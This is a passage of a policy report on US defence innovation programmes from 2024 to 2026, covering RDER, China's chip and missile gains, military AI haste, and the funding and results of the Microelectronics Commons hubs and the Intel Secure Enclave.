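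Shyu blamed Congress for the delays. "I asked for a full cup of water, you gave me less than half," she told reporters. In the first year, however, Congress provided about three-quarters of the request. Her complaint about timing was stronger. In a March 2024 speech, reported in Breaking Defense's *Shyu* (2024), she said late budgets left her half a year to spend a year's money. She had used only the first $50 million because she did not know how much APFIT would eventually receive.

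"Our adversary doesn't have the same constraints," she added. China's government doesn't have to wait for Congress, but its armed forces may still have trouble adopting technology. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, the Chinese military set up a "rapid response small group" in Shenzhen in 2018 to adopt commercial technologies, which suggests that its ordinary channels weren't working well.

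Shyu also argued in RDER's defence that its main customers were the combatant commands rather than the services. This explains why the services were unenthusiastic, but they still hold most of the money for buying equipment. Only five of the nine successful projects had dedicated funding. Shyu had said at Aspen that not every prototype would reach production because the services had limited budgets and would choose what they needed most.

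The Senate bill went no further after the committee approved it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Department of Defense Appropriations*. The Pentagon later eliminated RDER in its fiscal year 2026 budget to "streamline defense innovation redundancy", according to Maher (2025) in *Pentagon terminates RDER program, military services assuming responsibility in FY-25*.

Alexander Lovett, the official in charge of prototyping, gave a more positive explanation in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon officials tout rapid experimentation at courtyard showcase* (2025). He said that RDER had been "institutionalized" and that the department no longer needed a separate programme. The field trials continued, and some of the projects did well. The maker of Vanilla, a drone that can fly for more than a week, expected to increase production from one a month to four. But the money to expand production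 now went through the services, and RDER existed because Hyten did not trust the services to look after the commands' needs.

### Is China catching up?

To outpace China, the United States has to be ahead now and stay ahead. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the chip in Huawei's latest phone was "years behind what we have" (Hawkins and Diaz 2024, *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*). The label "7-nanometer" refers to a generation of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer. Her department restricted chip exports to China, and she offered the gap as proof that the policy worked. Even if she was right about the gap, we can't tell from its size in one year whether it was closing.

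ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, found that applicants from China filed 55% of the world's chip patent applications in 2021–2022, twice as many as Americans did, and that in 2022 they also overtook Americans and Japanese in patents granted. But China's chip industry had a research intensity (roughly, research spending as a share of sales) of 7.6%, against 18.8% for America's. ITIF thought that China would find it very difficult to build a complete chip industry alone, particularly under export controls. The patent counts are weak evidence of catching up, because a company can file many patents of little value. The spending gap is better evidence of an American lead in 2024, though a country copying known methods may need to spend less than one inventing them.

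American forces benefit from a lead in the newest chips only if the chips get into their equipment, and the Pentagon's security rules kept many of those chips out.

Missiles are a more direct test of Shyu's argument, and the evidence on them is worse for her. She had named hypersonic weapons as a field in which China was advancing quickly. The Washington Times (2026) reported a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment from the previous year that China had 600 hypersonic missiles and would have 4,000 hypersonic weapons by 2035. The 2035 figure is a forecast and could easily be wrong. If it's even roughly right, China is adding advanced weapons in large numbers, and the United States can't assume that it will be using a few good weapons against many crude ones.

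### Quality and quantity

China had about 3,500 missiles by 2024, about 50% more than four years earlier, according to Pentagon figures that the Taipei Times (2025) cited from The New York Times. The growth was uneven after that. According to April 2026 figures reported by The Washington Times, the numbers of short-range, medium-range and intercontinental missiles had not changed over the previous year, and ground-launched cruise missiles had fallen from 400 to 300. Most of the 900 short-range missiles were within range of Taiwan.

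Shyu was right that the United States doesn't need 3,501 missiles of its own, but the number of interceptors it needs depends directly on how many missiles China can fire. The Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* argues that American interceptor stocks are too small for a war with China, and that a severe enough shortage could lead to strategic defeat. Better technology can ease this problem, for example by destroying launchers or making each interception cheaper. Until that technology is in service, having high-quality interceptors won't help much once they run out.

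Christian Brose, chief strategy officer of the weapons company Anduril, made a broader version of this point at Aspen in 2023, sitting beside Shyu. He said the United States had plenty of innovation, but very little of it led to large-scale change. If a commander finds that three drones work but nobody buys him a thousand, he said, the exercise is "theater". Anduril sells drones, so it would gain from the large orders he recommended. But he was right about the problem, and Shyu didn't really disagree. She replied that she had $100 million one year to help ten small companies move into production and $150 million the next for eleven, and that this was as much as she could do with limited money.

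Shyu wanted quantity as well as quality. She supported Replicator, which was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, and "product to scale" was one of her three valleys. But she rejected building the same things as China in the same numbers. She was less able to deliver quantity, because her own office's programmes were strongest at finding and testing new equipment, while producing it in large numbers depended on the military services and Congress.

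The same problem was still unsolved in 2026, even as the Pentagon sought a larger budget. Kurt Freshley of the technology company Valinor told Defense One (2026) that a bigger total would not necessarily mean more money for new competitors, and that what mattered was "whether new entrants can compete and deliver". Ukraine offers some support for combining the two aims. Its government allocated about $20 billion to military research and development that year, and its companies were quickly turning constant experiments into new weapons. But Ukraine is fighting a war on its own territory, while American companies have to judge whether the Pentagon will still want their drones in five years.

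### Haste and military AI

Shyu's emphasis on speed carries a particular risk with AI. Officials who believe they are in a race may deploy an autonomous weapon before they understand how it fails, and their rivals may feel pressure to do the same. In her February testimony, Shyu discussed AI research and autonomous weapons but not how the Pentagon would check that such weapons were safe.

A month after that testimony, CNAS argued for haste. It said that China was innovating too, that there was "no time to waste", and that the Pentagon needed support from Congress to move fast and take risks. This is good advice when the main risk is losing money. If the department buys a few hundred cheap drones that turn out to be poor, it loses a modest sum and learns something. The advice is less convincing for software that helps choose targets, where a mistake can kill the wrong people or widen a war.

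RDER's trials are a partial reply, since moving fast in Shyu's sense included testing with troops. She acknowledged that some of the first projects were not ready after their initial demonstrations and needed another round. Hicks defended the programme in 2024 as a source of rigour about "what is and isn't ready to scale". But a week with the National Guard is a much better test of whether a drone survives being dropped than of how its software behaves when an enemy tries to deceive it. Rare errors may not appear in so short a trial.

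The question became more pressing after Shyu left. In July 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every squad have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026. Later that month Lovett said that the surviving field trials would focus largely on autonomous systems for the next few years.

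## Projects, AI hardware and the hubs after Shyu, 2024–2026

### Following the money

The Pentagon did not fund any chip projects until the hubs were a year old. In September 2024 it awarded $269 million to 33 projects, and in October it awarded another $160 million, mostly to the hubs. On 29 October, Hicks (2024) said in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen H. Hicks* that the total so far was nearly $700 million.

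Shyu's figure probably already included the $160 million from October, although the Pentagon didn't announce it until 8 November, according to MeriTalk. The awards of 2023 and September 2024 total $507 million, and they reach $667 million only when the October money is included.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Invests Additional $160 Million in CHIPS Act Funds* divides the money into $148 million for the hubs' equipment, running costs and training, $10 million for shared design software and cloud computing, and $2 million for a late project. The individual hub awards it lists total only $143 million. The shared software addresses one of the first complaints in Shyu's 2022 request, the price of design licences.

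The next large round of awards came in April 2026, when NSTXL's *Microelectronics Commons Project Year 2 Awards Announced* (2026) reported more than $200 million for a second year of work.

| Awarded | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Starting the eight hubs | $238 million |
| September 2024 | 33 projects | $269 million |
| October 2024 | Hubs, design software, one project | $160 million |
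| April 2026 (announced) | Second year of 26 projects | over $200 million |
| Total | | about $870 million |

By then Congress had provided four of the five yearly instalments, or $1.6 billion. Overhead explains part of the gap between that sum and the announced awards. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Budget Estimates* (2024) lists only $320 million of that year's $400 million for the hubs and their projects, with $41 million for Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories and $39 million for administration. If the other years were similar, the hubs' share of the four instalments was about $1.3 billion, roughly $400 million more than the announced awards.

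That money may not have lapsed. Once an instalment has left the CHIPS fund, the Pentagon can spend it for as long as the rules of its research account allow. The Pentagon also had more projects to pay for: it opened a call for third-year proposals on 20 April 2026, Manufacturing Dive reported. The total above is a sum of figures from press releases, so it may miss unpublicised awards.

The second-year awards went to 26 of the 34 original projects. NSTXL said these had "demonstrated strong potential", which suggests that the Pentagon dropped some weaker projects, though others may have finished or run late.

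### Why a drone needs its own AI chip

The 2025 budget split the hub money equally among the six technical areas, so AI hardware was to get $53.3 million. Much of the military interest is in chips that run a trained AI model on a weapon or sensor rather than in a data centre.

In a war, a small drone that recognises vehicles in its camera images has to run the AI model itself, because the enemy would try to jam a radio link to a data centre or use its signal to find the drone. The power for the model comes from the same battery that turns the propellers. One data-centre processor can draw 700 watts or more, which is more than many small drones need to stay in the air.

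A modern radar can produce more raw data than a radio link can carry, so it has to pick out likely targets on the spot. In the nose of an aircraft or missile, the waste heat has few ways to escape. A jammer has to react quickly because some radars change frequency from one pulse to the next, and a jammer that takes a second to recognise the new signal is useless against them.

An AI chip uses much of its energy to move data. A neural network consists largely of stored numbers, called weights, which the chip multiplies by the incoming data. Conventional designs keep most of the weights in a separate memory chip, and fetching a number from it can take a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. A chip that stores its weights close to the circuits that use them can do the same work on a much smaller battery.

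### New memories on ordinary silicon

The Stanford-led hub works on this problem through its CMOS+X Route. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) is the standard way of building silicon circuits, and X stands for any new material or device a research team wants to add. Semiconductor Today's *California DREAMS and Pacific Northwest AI Hub unite* describes the route as a national platform that gives teams from several hubs access to CMOS fabrication.

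In a typical process of this kind, a foundry first makes a wafer with ordinary transistors and some of the wiring. A research fab then adds the new memory directly above this logic, usually at less than about 400°C, because more heat would damage the metal underneath. Many of the new memories keep their contents without power, so a sensor can switch off between readings and restart with its model still loaded.

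The added devices have to behave alike, which is difficult to achieve. A neural network may still recognise a truck if one memory cell in a thousand stores the wrong weight, but it may fail if the cells drift with temperature. A laboratory sample of a few dozen cells will not reveal this problem, which is a good argument for the hub. Semiconductor Today reported in November 2026 that multiple projects were progressing through the route.

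Like the Stanford-led hub, the Arizona hub, SWAP, is working on AI hardware. Its SLEAC project aims to make low-energy AI computers that can withstand radiation in space. A satellite with such a computer could examine its own images and send down only the useful ones. The chip must use little power because a satellite has limited solar power and can lose heat only by radiating it away.

It is difficult to make a circuit both energy-efficient and resistant to radiation. Lowering its voltage saves energy but also reduces the electric charge that represents each bit, so a passing particle can flip the bit more easily. Engineers can run three copies of a circuit and use the majority result, but this takes roughly three times the energy. Memories that store data magnetically are one possible way to avoid this trade-off, since a particle strike doesn't easily disturb them. SLEAC received a second-year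 award in April 2026 and was still in development, according to 3D InCites' *SWAP Hub Earns DoW Year 2 Award Investment from NSTXL* (2026).

In the same hub, the company Idaho Scientific leads ARC-V, a $12.5 million programme to develop a processor chiplet with extra protection against attack, for aerospace, defence and later commercial use. That sum is small compared with the cost of developing a large commercial chip.

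The hubs make prototypes, not the leading processors used to train large AI models. They could not make those processors on this budget, since the programme's whole $2 billion is a tenth of the price Coleman gives for one new fab. If a blockade of Taiwan cut off the supply of those processors, a hub could not replace it.

### Intel and the Secure Enclave

A separate programme, the Secure Enclave, handles production. In September 2024 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department gave Intel the first order in a $3 billion effort to create "an end-to-end production capability" for advanced military chips (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). The money pays for improvements to commercial fabs.

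This partly solves the problem of the Pentagon being a small customer, because Intel's own processors keep the fab busy and the Pentagon's orders don't have to cover its cost. But Intel's foundry division lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and only $293 million of its $5.8 billion in revenue came from outside customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*.

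Intel prepared for the Secure Enclave through RAMP-C, a Pentagon programme that ran from 2021 to July 2026. RAMP-C paid companies to make test chips on 18A, an advanced Intel process, before the design tools were finished. Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Boeing and Northrop Grumman took part. Stu Pann, then head of Intel's foundry business, said customers normally wouldn't work with such immature tools.

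When it completed the programme, Intel said defence contractors had made and tested early product prototypes and could now move to the Secure Enclave for volume production. In its announcement, Intel did not name any customers or any chips delivered to the armed forces. Tom's Hardware pointed out that secrecy may be the reason.

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's subsidies into a shareholding. The government would put $8.9 billion into Intel's stock, using $5.7 billion in unpaid factory grants and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave award, while Intel promised to keep meeting its Secure Enclave obligations. An escrow account holds the shares for the $3.2 billion, and Intel releases them as the government pays it for the Secure Enclave work, so the payments give a rough measure of progress.

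In its accounts to 27 June 2026, Intel (2026) reported releasing 13 million of these shares in six months, with 143 million still in escrow. At the deal's price of a little over $20 a share, Intel had received about $270 million and had about $2.9 billion still to come, which would take more than five years at that pace. Payments can speed up once production does, but in mid-2026 most of the work that the government had agreed to buy had yet to be done.

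The Secure Enclave is also a poor next step for many Commons prototypes. The 18A process is for fast digital chips. Intel has the same reasons as any high-volume manufacturer to keep unfamiliar materials out of its fabs, so a gallium nitride radar chip has to be made elsewhere.

### Emil Michael's priorities

Shyu left in January 2025, before any of the funded projects had run for a year. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, took over her post that May. In September the administration renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War. In November 2025 Michael cut the 14 critical technology areas to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying forces under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, directed energy, and hypersonics. AI remained on the list, but microelectronics was no longer a separate area.

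The Commons survived this because Congress had already appropriated its money up to fiscal year 2027. Michael told its annual meeting in early 2026 that it was "well funded" and had "a life of its own so that it will endure", as quoted in NSTXL's *How Microelectronics Commons is Delivering Results and Strengthening America’s Edge in 2026* (2026). He said he wanted to concentrate on projects that were working and get them funding outside the laboratories. This prioritizes finding customers over maintaining the network, which is reasonable for the last two years of a five-year grant.

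Decisions at the Commerce Department may have hurt the Commons more than the new list did. Shenoy had counted on Commerce's National Semiconductor Technology Center to help prototypes reach production. In August 2025 Commerce cancelled the $7.4 billion award to Natcast, the nonprofit organisation that ran the centre, saying that Natcast's creation had broken federal law. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) lists the projects lost with the award, including a planned prototyping facility in partnership with Arizona State University, which leads the SWAP hub. Commerce also cancelled or paused its awards for advanced packaging, including one for a $100 million project at the same university.

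Commerce now plans to run the centre itself. The law requires it to work with the defense secretary to set the centre up, but in May 2026 its officials told GAO that they had not yet spoken to the Pentagon about it. The designers of the Commons had expected the centre to be one of the places where teams could take working prototypes, but it was not available in 2026.

### Two California hubs become one

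In November 2026 the Stanford-led AI hardware hub merged into California DREAMS, the hub led by the University of Southern California (USC). Compound Semiconductor's *California DREAMS and Northwest AI form 'superhub'* reported the merger on 24 November. USC leads the combined hub, and Stanford runs its AI hardware division under H.-S. Philip Wong, an electrical engineer.

The hub's full name is the California DREAMS and Northwest SI Superhub. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The hub's "SI hardware" is the same low-power circuitry as before, and the new name doesn't mean that Stanford is now building chips for superhuman AI.

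The two hubs complement each other. California DREAMS specialises in radio-frequency chips and compound semiconductors, and its MOSIS 2.0 service takes a customer's design through fabrication, packaging and testing. The service had begun processing its first outside orders by October 2024, according to Hicks. Customers can now also use it to access the Stanford hub's CMOS+X Route, an arrangement that Steve Crago, the director of California DREAMS, described as a "single storefront".

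Money may also have played a part. The Stanford-led hub had received the least of the eight hubs over the two rounds of awards, $30.6 million against $53.9 million for its new partner. The last federal instalment was already running, so both had to prepare to operate on fees and outside contracts, and sharing one sales and support operation should make that cheaper. The risk for AI hardware is that a division has less control over its budget than a hub does.

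### Chips made and chips in use

GAO's August 2026 audit covered Commerce's programmes and did not assess the Commons. The main figures on the Commons' results come from NSTXL, which is paid to manage the consortium (the 2025 budget set aside $12 million for this work). In March 2026 NSTXL reported that the programme had made more than 61,000 chips in the United States, advanced over 220 technologies and attracted $1.2 billion in matching investment.

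The number of chips shows very little about how much the hubs can make unless we also know the chips' sizes and the share that worked. A wafer 200 millimetres across has room for about 7,000 chips measuring two millimetres by two, so nine wafers would be enough for the whole total, but larger chips would need many more.

A better measure is the technology readiness level, a scale from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for equipment proven in real operations. The Commons aimed to take chips through levels 3 to 5, roughly from a laboratory proof of concept to a component tested in realistic conditions. NSTXL counted 14 rises in level across the programme, so at most 14 of the 220 technologies had moved up. That is a modest result, though the first projects were only about 18 months old and moving up one level can take years.

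Membership is the weakest measure of results, because an organisation can join a hub without designing or buying a chip. The programme's website, Microelectronics Commons, lists 1,600 active members and 123 training initiatives. NSTXL said in March 2026 that the network had more than doubled in the past year, to over 1,500 organisations. But Hicks had already counted more than 1,200 in October 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that growth.

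*Penn State unveils new semiconductor research capabilities* (Oberdick, 2026) reports that Penn State University opened new facilities on 19 October 2026 with $4.3 million in funding and in-kind support through the Ohio-led hub. The facilities include a machine for growing semiconductor films, a microscope that maps materials across whole wafers, and a system for adding metal contacts. The hub's leaders chose the equipment partly because it is compatible with industrial processes, so a recipe that works at Penn State should need fewer changes in a commercial fab. This is progress on the obstacle Coleman identified, but the facilities opened more than three years after the hub won its first award.

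NSTXL's March 2026 account named no weapons programme that had adopted a chip from the hubs. It would be surprising if many had, because projects that began in late 2024 had to design their chips, wait for a fab to make them, and test and often redesign them before a cautious weapons programme would consider them. Shyu had treated the Commons as a long-term investment, but the federal money is for five years, and the hubs will have to find customers before it runs out.
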